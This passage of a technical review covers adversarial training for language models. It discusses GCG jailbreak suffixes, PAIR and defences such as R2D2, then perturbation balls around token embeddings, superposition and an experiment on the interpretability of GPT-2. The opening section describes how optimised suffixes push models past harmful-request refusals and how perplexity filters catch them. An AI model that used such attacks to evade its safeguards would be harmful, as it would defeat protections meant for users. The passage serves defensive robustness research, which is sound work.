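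The training data can also teach a model a shortcut, which is to refuse any prompt that ends in gibberish. R2D2 and Fu and colleagues attack only harmful requests, so every training prompt with a gibberish suffix calls for a refusal. Such suffixes are easy to detect. Jain and colleagues flagged text that was too improbable under a language model, and this caught nearly every GCG suffix they tried. The perturbation set also includes fluent suffixes, which lack this cue, but GCG rarely finds them.

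Role-play prompts and PAIR succeeded less often, which suggests that the models learned more than this shortcut, unless they became more likely to refuse requests in general. Researchers could test for the shortcut directly by adding optimised gibberish to harmless requests and counting the refusals.

The results for R2D2 and for Fu and colleagues' models concern attack success and general ability, so they do not show whether suffix training makes a model easier to interpret. Researchers could test this by using Cardoso and colleagues' procedure to optimise text for directions in models with and without suffix training. Raters would then judge how clear the patterns are, without knowing which model each string came from. Engstrom and colleagues did a similar experiment on image networks, in which they maximised single coordinates.

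### Comparison with the L2 ball

The same rule defines the suffix set for every prompt, without a list of synonyms or a dictionary. Every member is a sequence of tokens that the model can process, although some split into different tokens when typed as text. In these respects, the suffix set is more like the L2 ball than a set of word substitutions is.

The desired response stays the same only if it does not depend on the added text. That is a reasonable assumption for most harmful requests, but not for arithmetic or ordinary conversation, where a few extra words often change the right answer. Gradients help choose candidates, but the search still needs hundreds of model runs per step and may miss much stronger attacks.

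The length L is set independently of the model, as the radius of an L2 ball is, but it is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Jain and colleagues' alternative, a limit on the number of model evaluations, better describes an attacker's resources. However, it also makes the budget depend on the search method, so a better algorithm could make a robust feature non-robust even if the permitted text stayed the same.

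## Balls around token embeddings

An attacker with access to a model's token embeddings can shift them by any amount in any direction. Adversarial training can limit each shift to a ball, which contains every vector within a fixed distance of the token's original embedding, including vectors that match no token. It can then use PGD to search the ball, much as it does on images.

For a text of n tokens and embeddings with d coordinates, one training step runs as follows:

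1. The model looks up the tokens' embeddings and stacks them into an n × d matrix X.
2. The attack starts from a matrix δ of the same shape, filled with zeros or small random numbers.
3. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ at X + δ, and adds αg/‖g‖ to δ. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives every step the length α, however steep the loss is.
4. If ‖δ‖ is now greater than ε, it shrinks δ to length ε, as with the L2 ball.
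5. After K rounds of steps 3 and 4, an ordinary training step lowers the loss at X + δ.

Suppose the text is a single token whose embedding has two coordinates, ε is 0.2, α is 0.1 and the gradient is always (3, 4). Each step adds (0.06, 0.08). The third step takes δ to (0.18, 0.24), which has length 0.3, and the projection shrinks it to (0.12, 0.16).

The number of rows in X stays the same throughout, so no radius, however large, allows the attacker to insert or delete a token.

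### Variants of the ball

The limit ε can apply to the whole text or to each token. A whole-text norm requires ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖² ≤ ε², so the attacker can move one token by ε or each of 100 tokens by ε/10. A per-token norm lets every token move by the full ε. If the loss is roughly linear and has gradient gᵢ at token i, the attacker can raise it by about ε√(Σ‖gᵢ‖²) under the whole-text norm and εΣ‖gᵢ‖ under the per-token norm. With 100 gradients of equal length, the per-token increase is ten times as large for the same ε. Recent training methods for chat models, such as the one in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), put a separate ball around each embedding. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) does the same in its theoretical model.

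The radius can be an absolute number or a share of the embeddings' own length. With an absolute radius, a model can weaken the attack without becoming more robust. Suppose the first layer multiplies each embedding e by a matrix A. If training makes every embedding c times longer and divides A by c, the layer's output under attack becomes

(A/c)(ce + δ) = Ae + Aδ/c

The output on unaltered text doesn't change, but the attack has only 1/c of its former effect. A radius that grows with the embeddings prevents the model from weakening the attack this way.

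An attack that takes one step of length ε from zero finds the worst δ only if the loss is linear across the ball. Taking more steps lets the attack follow a curved loss, but each step requires another forward and backward pass.

### From Miyato and colleagues to FreeLB

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced the approach for text, using one step and a whole-text norm. Their classifiers were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time. To stop the model from escaping by enlarging its embeddings, they replaced each embedding v with

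v̄ = (v − E(v)) / √Var(v)

where common words count for more in the mean and the variance. Each coordinate then has mean zero and variance one over the training text.

This normalisation also shows how small their budget was. They used 256 coordinates for the IMDB film reviews, so a typical embedding had a length of about √256 = 16. A review averaged 239 words, which gives X a length of about 247. A radius of 5.0, which worked well, is about 2% of that length. Even if the whole perturbation were applied to one word, it would move that word's embedding by only about 31% of its length.

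Adversarial training lowered the error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random perturbations lowered it only to 7.20%. Miyato and colleagues explain that in a high-dimensional space, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and so barely raises the loss. They also tried a version that penalises changes in the model's own prediction. Because this version needs no labels, it could also learn from unlabelled reviews, and it lowered the error rate to 5.91%.

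They proposed the method only as a regulariser, to make the classifier smoother and improve its accuracy on ordinary text. They did not present it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

Adversarial training also rearranged the embeddings. In the ordinary model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words fit the same grammatical slots. After adversarial training it was the 19th, and the cosine distance between them (one minus the cosine) had grown from 0.361 to 0.463. "Good" fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Training with random perturbations instead left each word among the other's ten nearest neighbours. If a small move from "good" towards "bad" raises the loss, moving the words apart can reduce the adversarial loss. The new arrangement better reflects distinctions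 that matter for the task, but the evidence covers only a few sentiment words, which sentiment training would probably affect most.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) moved the method to transformers. It takes two or three steps from a random starting point and keeps the whole-text norm. It saves computation by reusing the backward pass for δ, which also gives the gradients of the weights with almost no extra computation. Ordinary PGD training uses only the weight gradients from the last step. FreeLB averages them over all K steps and then updates the weights once, so the model trains on every point along the attack's path.

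Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they did not normalise the embeddings, which training could still change. The model could therefore reduce the effect of the perturbations by lengthening its embeddings, but they used the method only for fine-tuning, which gives a model less time to do this.

On GLUE, a collection of nine language understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large, a more thoroughly pretrained relative, from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues find this difference from images surprising, because adversarial training on images usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. The size of the ball may explain part of the difference, because a model can become smooth in a region that contains no other text without losing much accuracy.

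They also searched for the largest increase in loss inside a small ball around each example, using 2,000 PGD steps on RoBERTa-large. The table gives the median over examples that all three models classified correctly.

| Task | Ordinary training | PGD training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 0.00051 | 0.00047 | 0.00030 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.00061 | 0.01282 | 0.00014 |
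| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.0102 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 |

FreeLB has the lowest figure on every task, but the ordinary model's median loss hardly changes either. Zhu and colleagues shrank each ball until the FreeLB model classified everything in it correctly, which favours that model. However, FreeLB also did best when they used the PGD-trained model to set the radius. The figure for PGD training on CoLA is high partly because that model was already less confident, since its loss on unaltered sentences was also much higher.

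### Whether another token lies in the ball

Zhu and colleagues describe their attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no edit could produce. That would be true only if the ball also contained the edits. To check whether it does, take two embeddings a and b, both of length r, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Then

‖a − b‖² = r² + r² − 2r²c = 2r²(1 − c)

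If the radius is a share ε of the length, b lies in the ball around a only when 2r²(1 − c) ≤ ε²r², which means

c ≥ 1 − ε²/2

For ε = 0.1, the cosine c must be at least 0.995, an angle of less than six degrees. To reach a vector nearer to b than to a, the attacker only has to pass the midpoint between them. The distance between a and b must then be less than 2εr, which requires only c > 1 − 2ε².

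| Radius as a share of the embedding's length | Cosine needed for another token to lie in the ball | Cosine above which some vector in the ball is nearer to another token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.955 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 (always) |

Real embeddings differ in length, but allowing for this hardly relaxes the condition. If b can have any length, it can lie in the ball only if its cosine with a is at least √(1 − ε²), which is still about 0.995 for ε = 0.1. With that ε, a token whose embedding is more than 10% longer or shorter than a cannot lie in the ball.

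The neighbours that Miyato and colleagues report are not nearly this close. In their ordinary model, the 15 nearest neighbours of "great" had cosine distances from 0.244 to 0.399, so the closest had a cosine of about 0.76. After training with the two adversarial methods, the distances ranged from 0.159 to 0.331. If the two vectors are equally long, a neighbour at 0.159 is 0.56 vector lengths away. An attacker who used the whole budget on that word could move it only 0.31 lengths, so for this word at least, the ball contained no substitution.

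There seems to be no readily available published figure for the distance from each input embedding to its nearest neighbour in GPT-2, the small language model used in the main interpretability experiment on embedding-space training. *Traveling Words* (2023) does give an average embedding length of 3.959, so a relative radius of 0.1 is about 0.4 in absolute terms. Common words such as "for" and "in" have the shortest embeddings and rare tokens the longest, so a fixed absolute radius allows larger perturbations, relative to embedding length, at common words. The local dimension of the space also varies from token to token, according to estimates in *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024).

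Cosines between token embeddings are harder to interpret when the embeddings share a mean direction. The online post *Mapping the semantic void* reports that the embeddings of GPT-J, another open language model, have lengths close to 2 and a mean 1.718 from the origin. If every length were exactly 2, the mean cosine between two tokens would be 1.718²/2², or about 0.74. A cosine that would indicate close neighbours in Miyato and colleagues' centred embeddings is therefore about average in GPT-J.

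The shared part cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another, so the condition of 0.995 still holds. But the shared part makes a relative radius larger than its percentage suggests. Without it, GPT-J's embeddings have a typical length of about 1.02, so a radius of 0.2, which is 10% of the full length, is nearly 20% of what distinguishes one token from another. Two tokens chosen at random are still about 1.45 apart, seven times the radius. We can't tell from these averages how close near-duplicates such as "film" and "Film" are.

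Measurements on newer models suggest that there are exceptions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots the distances between tokens' output vectors, which a model uses to score possible next tokens. The distances are concentrated in Pythia and OPT but reach down to zero in Llama and OLMo, so some tokens in those two models have nearly identical vectors. However, output vectors can differ from input embeddings, and a distribution over all pairs does not show how far a typical token is from its nearest neighbour. The weights of all these models are public, so a short program could measure nearest-neighbour distances between the input embeddings of any of them.

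At a relative radius of 0.1, the ball around most tokens probably contains no other token and therefore no real edit. Training could still help against edits if the smoothness it produces extends beyond the ball, as it did for the image networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested. The ball's definition doesn't determine whether robustness transfers in this way.

### Turning a perturbed vector back into text

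To interpret an attack, researchers have to translate X + δ into words. The obvious method replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. In a small ball, the nearest token is the original one, so the translated text shows no change. Barham and Feizi (2019) observed this in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* with three training methods on IMDB. At the settings that gave the best classifiers, the perturbed vectors generally stayed closer to the original word than to any other.

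A larger perturbation does not solve the problem. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimised a single vector, without confining it to a ball, until it changed a reasoning model's behaviour. Replacing that vector with the nearest token consistently removed the effect. Adding noise during the search widened the region where the vector worked, but not enough to include a token. Moving the vector to the nearest token at regular intervals during the search also failed.

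Another method uses only the direction of the perturbation δ, and picks the word whose direction from the original has the highest cosine with δ. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, applied this to unrestricted perturbations and got nonsensical replacements. The method matched "practise" to "UNFORTUNETELY" in one sentence and the end-of-sentence marker to "Analyze" in another. In 256 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.06, so even the best match among tens of thousands of words can point in a very different direction from δ. The chosen word then explains very little about why the loss rose.

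### Perturbations that point towards words

Sato and colleagues therefore restricted the directions instead of translating afterwards. For an embedding w and a neighbouring word's embedding wₖ, they define the unit vector

dₖ = (wₖ − w) / ‖wₖ − w‖

and allow only perturbations of the form α₁d₁ + … + α₁₀d₁₀, where the neighbours are the ten nearest words. The gradient now applies to the weights α. The largest weight names the word towards which the attack mainly pushes. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with their own version of Miyato and colleagues' method.

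| Task | Ordinary | Any direction | Towards words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, error | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews, error | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| DBpedia topics, error | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| Grammatical errors, F0.5 score (higher is better) | 39.21 | 42.28 | 42.26 |

The restriction barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. It also produced actual adversarial text, which the unrestricted method rarely did. Sato and colleagues took the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the word it was moving towards. In a negative review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched the prediction from negative to positive, although the meaning stayed the same.

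In another review, the attack pushed "better" towards "worse", which may change the correct label. Lists of nearest neighbours in embedding space have the same fault as the poor substitution lists, because the ordinary embeddings put "bad" among the closest neighbours of "good".

The weights can also be negative or spread over several words, so the perturbation may lead away from a neighbour or between several of them. Barham and Feizi's sparse projected gradient descent (SPGD) instead restricts each word's perturbation to the direction of a single neighbour. It first computes an unrestricted perturbation rᵢ for each word. It then picks the unit direction u, from the word to one of its 15 nearest neighbours, that best matches rᵢ, and keeps only the component along it, (rᵢ · u)u. Finally, it sets the weaker perturbations to zero so that only a quarter of the words move. Training changes the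 embeddings, so the program recomputes the neighbours every 50 batches.

On IMDB, SPGD was 93.54% accurate, compared with 93.58% for both earlier methods and 92.69% without adversarial training. Barham and Feizi also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.93, which the unrestricted method raised by 4.60, Sato and colleagues' method by 5.93 and SPGD by 1.09.

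Much of this improvement may come from moving fewer words. A quarter of 4.60 is 1.15, so leaving three quarters of the words alone could account for most of the difference from the unrestricted method. This comparison is rough because SPGD also used a larger step size. Barham and Feizi suggest that more realistic adversarial examples make better regularisers. They did find higher accuracy when fewer words moved, but SPGD was no more accurate than the two less realistic methods. Their evidence that SPGD's sentences are easier to read is a few examples, without ratings by independent readers.

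Even SPGD trains on points that are not text. Moving the embedding of "good" part of the way toward "great" is a change in a clear direction, but no string produces the resulting vector. Getting a readable sentence requires moving the vector the rest of the way, and the loss at that sentence may differ from the loss during training.

### What the embedding ball keeps of the L2 ball

Gradient search works in these balls with almost no changes. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, PGD reached nearly the same maximum from 100 random starting points, whereas repeated GCG searches from one starting string gave different results. The same rule also defines the ball for every text, although a norm over the whole text allows less perturbation per token in a long text than in a short one.

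A ball around a token's embedding doesn't require a list of synonyms either, because distance between embeddings determines which changes are allowed. A model learns these distances largely from which words occur in similar contexts, so they reflect grammatical role as well as meaning and may not match what a reader would consider a small change.

People can't read an embedding that belongs to no token, so no human study can directly test the assumption that its label stays the same. Altered images can be tested this way, as Tramèr and colleagues' digits were. The assumption is still plausible when the original word's embedding is by far the nearest.

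The scale is also learned. Zhu and colleagues' best radii for RoBERTa-large ranged from 0.15 to 0.6 over eight GLUE tasks, and no standard outside the model determines which of these is a small change. Miyato and colleagues' normalisation fixes the overall size of the embeddings but not the distances between particular words, and training moved "good" and "bad" apart. Embeddings of the same dimension can also be spaced differently. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (2019) measured the distances from 319,000 words to their nearest neighbours in GloVe and fastText, two older collections of word vectors, and found that they varied more in fastText. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that tokens in models from the same family tend to have similar orientations relative to one another. But similar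 orientations don't give the models a common scale for distance, so the same ε can permit different changes in two models even on the same text.

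## What embedding-space training did to GPT-2's features and circuits

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether training a language model against perturbations within balls around its token embeddings makes it easier to interpret. Elimadi gave one copy of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) further training of this kind and another copy the same amount of ordinary training, then compared their internal features and circuits. The idea comes from research on superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. If superposition makes models vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce it, and the remaining features should interfere less with each other.

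### Why overlapping features help an attacker

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses an input x, whose coordinates are the features, into a shorter hidden vector h and then tries to rebuild the input:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If most features are zero in most inputs, the network can give many of them overlapping directions with little added error. Overlapping features are rarely active together, and ReLU removes small amounts of interference.

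An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Before the bias and the ReLU, the first output is the first row of WᵀW multiplied by the input. Without superposition, this row is (1, 0, 0, …), so only the first feature affects the first output. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so all the other features have small effects on that output too.

For example, suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, with unit-length directions spread as evenly as possible. The typical overlap between two features is then about 0.2, and each row of WᵀW has Euclidean length √5, or about 2.24. By the earlier calculation for linear scores, an L2 attacker with budget r can move an output by 2.24r, compared with r without superposition. If all overlaps are equally large, an L-infinity attacker who may change every feature by r can move the output by about 21r.

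Elhage and colleagues measured superposition by the number of features per dimension, calculated by dividing the sum of the squared weights in W by the number of dimensions in h. They allowed L2 attacks of up to 10% of the average input's norm. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They said this could explain why robust models are less accurate and perhaps easier to interpret, but hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

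Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks exploit the overlaps. For a small linear classifier with a narrow hidden layer, they derived the most damaging L2 perturbation from the directions that represent the classes. PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the derived one. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. For example, the faint texture in the earlier linear score was vulnerable even though it shared no dimension with another feature.

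### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training on their networks. This reduced superposition, but removing it completely took attacks as large as 80% of the input vector's length.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, examined this effect in more detail, using networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained on an equal mixture of unaltered and attacked inputs, with attacks limited to an L2 radius of 10% of the input's length. For the same data, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition predicted, so how the feature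 directions are arranged probably matters as well as how many there are.

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ResNet-18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained at L2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as reduced superposition, because an SAE has more to model when a network stores more features, and they could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the robust networks' activations vary mainly along fewer directions. Any compression method would then reconstruct them better, even if the features overlapped as much as before.

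Before the GPT-2 study, Elimadi (2026) examined which features the small networks give up in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. In the main experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, and treated the 70 weak features as non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

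The setup makes the exact match less surprising. At the highest sparsity, an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19, while the attack radius is about 0.95. The attacker can therefore erase a weak feature, or create a false one, using a fifth of that radius. A weak feature also contributes only about 1/900 as much to the squared error as a strong one, so the experiment cannot separate non-robust features from unimportant ones.

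Elimadi also limited the tests to sparsity levels at which the robust network consistently dropped more features than the ordinary one. These networks rebuild their input instead of predicting a label, so the experiment only approximates the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, as Elimadi acknowledges.

Larger networks can respond in the opposite way. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained an SAE on each network's activations and calculated each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. They defined the effective number of features as

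F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

Adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features in image classifiers with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in those with ten. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers. The increase in the late layers disappeared when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width. They conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as a defence and that networks without it have to drop some.

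Gorton and Lewis's result for ResNet-18 does not necessarily contradict this. Their networks had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which leaves less spare capacity than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The measures also differ, and an SAE might reconstruct activations accurately even if they are spread over more features. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the quality of the SAE and are useful only for comparisons.

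They did not test adversarial training on language models. Their account suggests that it should make GPT-2 Small lose features, because predicting the next token of web text is demanding for such a small network, but a much larger language model might gain features.

### Training the copies of GPT-2

Elimadi trained seven copies of the public GPT-2 Small checkpoint on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy, the standard model, minimised the ordinary next-token loss. The other six minimised

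(1 − α) · L_clean + α · L_adv

where L_clean is the loss on unaltered text and L_adv is the loss after ten PGD steps. The attack could move each token's embedding within an L2 ball whose radius was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length. The weight α was 0.2 or 0.5.

The analysis used two tasks. In indirect object identification, called the names task below, the model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads a sentence about something that lasted from 1732 to 17__ and should complete the second year with a number above 32. The score for this task is the total probability of the numbers above 32 minus that of the others, so it runs from −1 to 1.

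All seven copies answered between 99.4% and 99.6% of the names prompts correctly, compared with 99.7% for the original checkpoint. The table shows other differences between the copies. The second column gives the increase in loss caused by the attack, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The SAE figures are averages over three SAEs per model.

| Radius and α | Loss increase under attack | SAE error | Active SAE features, names task | Greater-Than score |
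|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.642 | 1.1528 | 1,601 | 0.671 |
| 5%, 0.2 | 0.655 | 1.1315 | 1,483 | 0.609 |
| 7.5%, 0.2 | 0.556 | 1.1277 | 1,408 | 0.584 |
| 10%, 0.2 | 0.495 | 1.1242 | 1,371 | 0.554 |
| 5%, 0.5 | 0.494 | 1.1432 | 1,370 | 0.559 |
| 7.5%, 0.5 | 0.413 | 1.1301 | 1,266 | 0.500 |
| 10%, 0.5 | 0.362 | 1.1260 | 1,182 | 0.442 |

An increase of 1.642 nats means the attack divided the probability of the correct next token by about 5.2 on average. For the model in the last row, it divided the probability by only about 1.4. Elimadi chose this model for the main comparison, and "the robust model" below refers to it.

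### Gradient masking and the failed run from scratch

A small increase in loss under attack shows that a model is robust only if the attack works. In gradient masking, the attack fails because the gradient no longer points towards harmful changes, even though such changes exist. Elhage and colleagues encountered this in their small networks. On very sparse inputs, the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, and no gradient passes through a ReLU when its output is zero. This made it hard to find attacks by gradient descent, so they calculated harmful perturbations directly from the weights.

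To check for masking, Elimadi compared the loss after a one-step attack with the loss after the ten-step attack and accepted a model only if the two differed by at most 0.10 nats. Four of the six adversarially trained copies passed. The difference was 0.041 nats for the robust model and 0.907 for the standard one. One step produced about 89% of the ten-step increase in loss on the robust model and about 45% on the standard model.

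This check detects models that have learned to withstand only a weak attack. Elimadi had seen an extreme case in an earlier attempt to train models from scratch. One model, trained against a one-step attack, had a loss of 1.20 nats under that attack and 24.70 nats under the ten-step one. A loss of 24.70 nats corresponds to a probability of about 2 in 100 billion for the correct token.

The check cannot detect gradient masking that defeats both attacks, because both follow the same model's gradients. Stronger tests would use many more steps, a gradient-free search, or perturbations found on the standard model and applied to the robust one. Elimadi reports none of these.

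The attempt to train from scratch also failed because the ordinary model had not learned the behaviour, so there was no circuit to compare. After 9.9 billion tokens, it answered only 55.4% of the names prompts correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Starting from the public checkpoint solved this problem, but the experiment therefore shows only how adversarial training changes existing features and circuits. Adversarial training from the start might produce different ones.

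Elimadi did not test the models on altered text, such as word substitutions, character edits or optimised suffixes. At a radius of 10%, the ball around most tokens probably contains no other token, so the measured robustness may not extend to anything an attacker could type.

### The sparse autoencoder results

Elimadi trained the SAEs on the 768-dimensional residual stream entering the eighth transformer block. Each SAE had a dictionary of 12,288 directions, with an average of 32 active per token. The mean squared reconstruction error was 1.1601 for the standard model and 1.1293 for the robust one, a reduction of 2.65%. (The errors in the table are slightly lower because they use a fixed activation threshold.) Three SAEs per model, trained from different random seeds, gave almost the same values, so the difference is small but reliable. The SAEs' training loss, which rescales every activation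 vector to the same length, was about 12% lower for the robust model.

The link between robustness and reconstruction is weaker than it appears in the main comparison. At every radius, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 made the model more robust but increased its SAE error. The models in the fourth and fifth rows of the table are almost equally robust, but their SAE errors differ by 0.019, about 70% of the difference between the standard and robust models.

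The number of active features follows robustness much more closely. A feature counts as active if it responds to any prompt at one of the positions that matter for the task, such as the names and the final word. With the first of the three SAEs for each model, the names task activated 1,612 features in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one, or 26% fewer. The other two SAEs gave similar counts. Either fewer features are active at these positions in the robust model, or the same ones recur across more of the prompts. The lower count does not mean that the robust model uses fewer features everywhere, because each SAE uses the same average number of features per token over ordinary text.

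Elimadi also estimated how much each feature contributes to the choice of name. The estimate multiplies the gradient of the name score with respect to the feature's activation by the change in that activation when the names are swapped. If the gradient is 0.5 and the activation changes from 3 to 1, the feature contributes 1. It took 343 features to reach 90% of the total absolute contribution in the standard model, and 276 in the robust model. These are 21.3% and 23.1% of each model's active features, so the robust model used fewer features, but its contributions were no more concentrated in a few.

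These measures do not show whether a person could understand the features. Elimadi did not ask anyone to rate them, whereas Cardoso and colleagues had people rate optimised strings. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs and evaluated them in eight ways. Better reconstruction for a given number of active features did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. One type of SAE reconstructed activations slightly worse than the others but separated concepts much better. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could even give every activation vector its own feature and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

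Feature counts have a similar weakness, because the number of features in an SAE depends partly on how it divides up what the model represents. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that responds to 95% of words starting with S and unpredictably misses the rest, because more specific features respond to those words instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks six SAEBench evaluations against a synthetic model with known features, and Elimadi summarises its findings as high noise or a weak ability to tell SAEs apart in several of them. These benchmarks also compare different SAEs on the same model, while Elimadi compares the same kind of SAE on two models whose activations may differ in other ways.

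To check whether the result depended on SAEs, Elimadi also measured how much the activations vary along different directions. The variance along the i-th most variable direction is roughly proportional to i^(−a), so a larger exponent a means the variance falls faster. Averaged over the layers, the exponent rose from 0.923 in the standard model to 0.987 in the robust one, and it increased steadily with robustness.

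This confirms that the difference is not just an artefact of SAEs. But it also supports the alternative explanation of Gorton and Lewis's result, since a faster fall makes activations easier to compress by any method. The robust GPT-2's activations are more compressible, which may be due to reduced superposition but isn't necessarily.

### Circuit size

To find the circuits, Elimadi represented GPT-2 as a graph whose main components are 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers (the blocks between the attention layers). Each of its 32,491 edges carries one component's output to a later component. For each edge, an attribution method estimated how much the task score would change if the edge carried its value from a prompt with the two names swapped. The method averages gradients over several points between the two prompts, because a gradient at one point can be misleading.

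Elimadi then kept the k highest-scoring edges as they were and gave all the others their values from the swapped prompt. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

F(k) = [Y(circuit) − Y(swapped)] / [Y(original) − Y(swapped)]

where Y is the score of the correct name minus that of the other one. If this difference is 3 on the original prompt, −3 on the swapped prompt and 2.4 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 90%.

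| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

To reach 70% faithfulness, the standard model needed 512 edges and the robust model needed 1,000. Both models reached 85% at 1,000 edges. For 90%, the standard model needed 4,000 edges and the robust model 1,000. For 95%, the standard model needed 16,000 edges, about half of the graph, and the robust model 2,000. Elimadi treats only the results from 85% upwards as a comparison of circuits, because smaller subgraphs do not reproduce the behaviour well enough.

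The ratios of four and eight are rough because Elimadi tested only a few circuit sizes. The robust model could have reached 90% anywhere between 512 and 1,000 edges, and the standard model anywhere between 2,000 and 4,000. The ratio at 90% is therefore between 2 and about 8. At 95%, it is between 4 and 16.

The robust model's faithfulness also fluctuates with circuit size, reaching 97% at 2,000 edges and falling to 92% at 4,000 before recovering. If a circuit had to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink from a factor of eight to a factor of two. The four-to-one result at 90% holds under the same requirement.

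The advantage at high faithfulness also appeared in the other five adversarially trained models, which needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%. But Elimadi compared all six with the same standard model, so if that model had an unusually large circuit, every comparison would be affected. A separate pair of models trained on another collection of web text is better evidence because it had its own standard model. That standard model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the robust one needed 1,000 and 2,000.

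Elimadi found each circuit only once, from 200 prompts, and did not measure how much circuit size varies between training runs. Another difficulty is self-repair. When some components are disabled, others can compensate, which makes the disabled ones appear unnecessary. Elimadi tested for this only in circuits of 10 to 14 components, which were far below 85% faithfulness, and not for the results at 90% and 95%.

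### Other explanations for the differences

The robust model may simply perform the tasks less strongly. It scored 0.442 on Greater-Than, compared with 0.671 for the standard model and 0.706 for the original checkpoint. It also used 36% fewer SAE features on that task, but a weaker behaviour could need fewer features, so Elimadi treats the reduction only as secondary evidence.

The names task has a less obvious form of the same problem. An answer counts as correct even if the right name wins by very little, so two models can both score above 99% with very different margins. Elimadi does not report the average margins. Comparing circuit sizes on prompts where the two models have similar margins would show whether the margins affect the comparison.

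The experiment also lacks a model trained on random perturbations of the same length, so it is unclear whether the differences come from searching for the worst perturbation or from training on noisy embeddings in general. In earlier work, random perturbations hardly helped Miyato and colleagues' classifiers, but random character edits accounted for more than half of the gain in robustness for CLIP's text encoder. Even if random perturbations raised GPT-2's loss much less than the worst ones, they could still change how the model arranges its activations.

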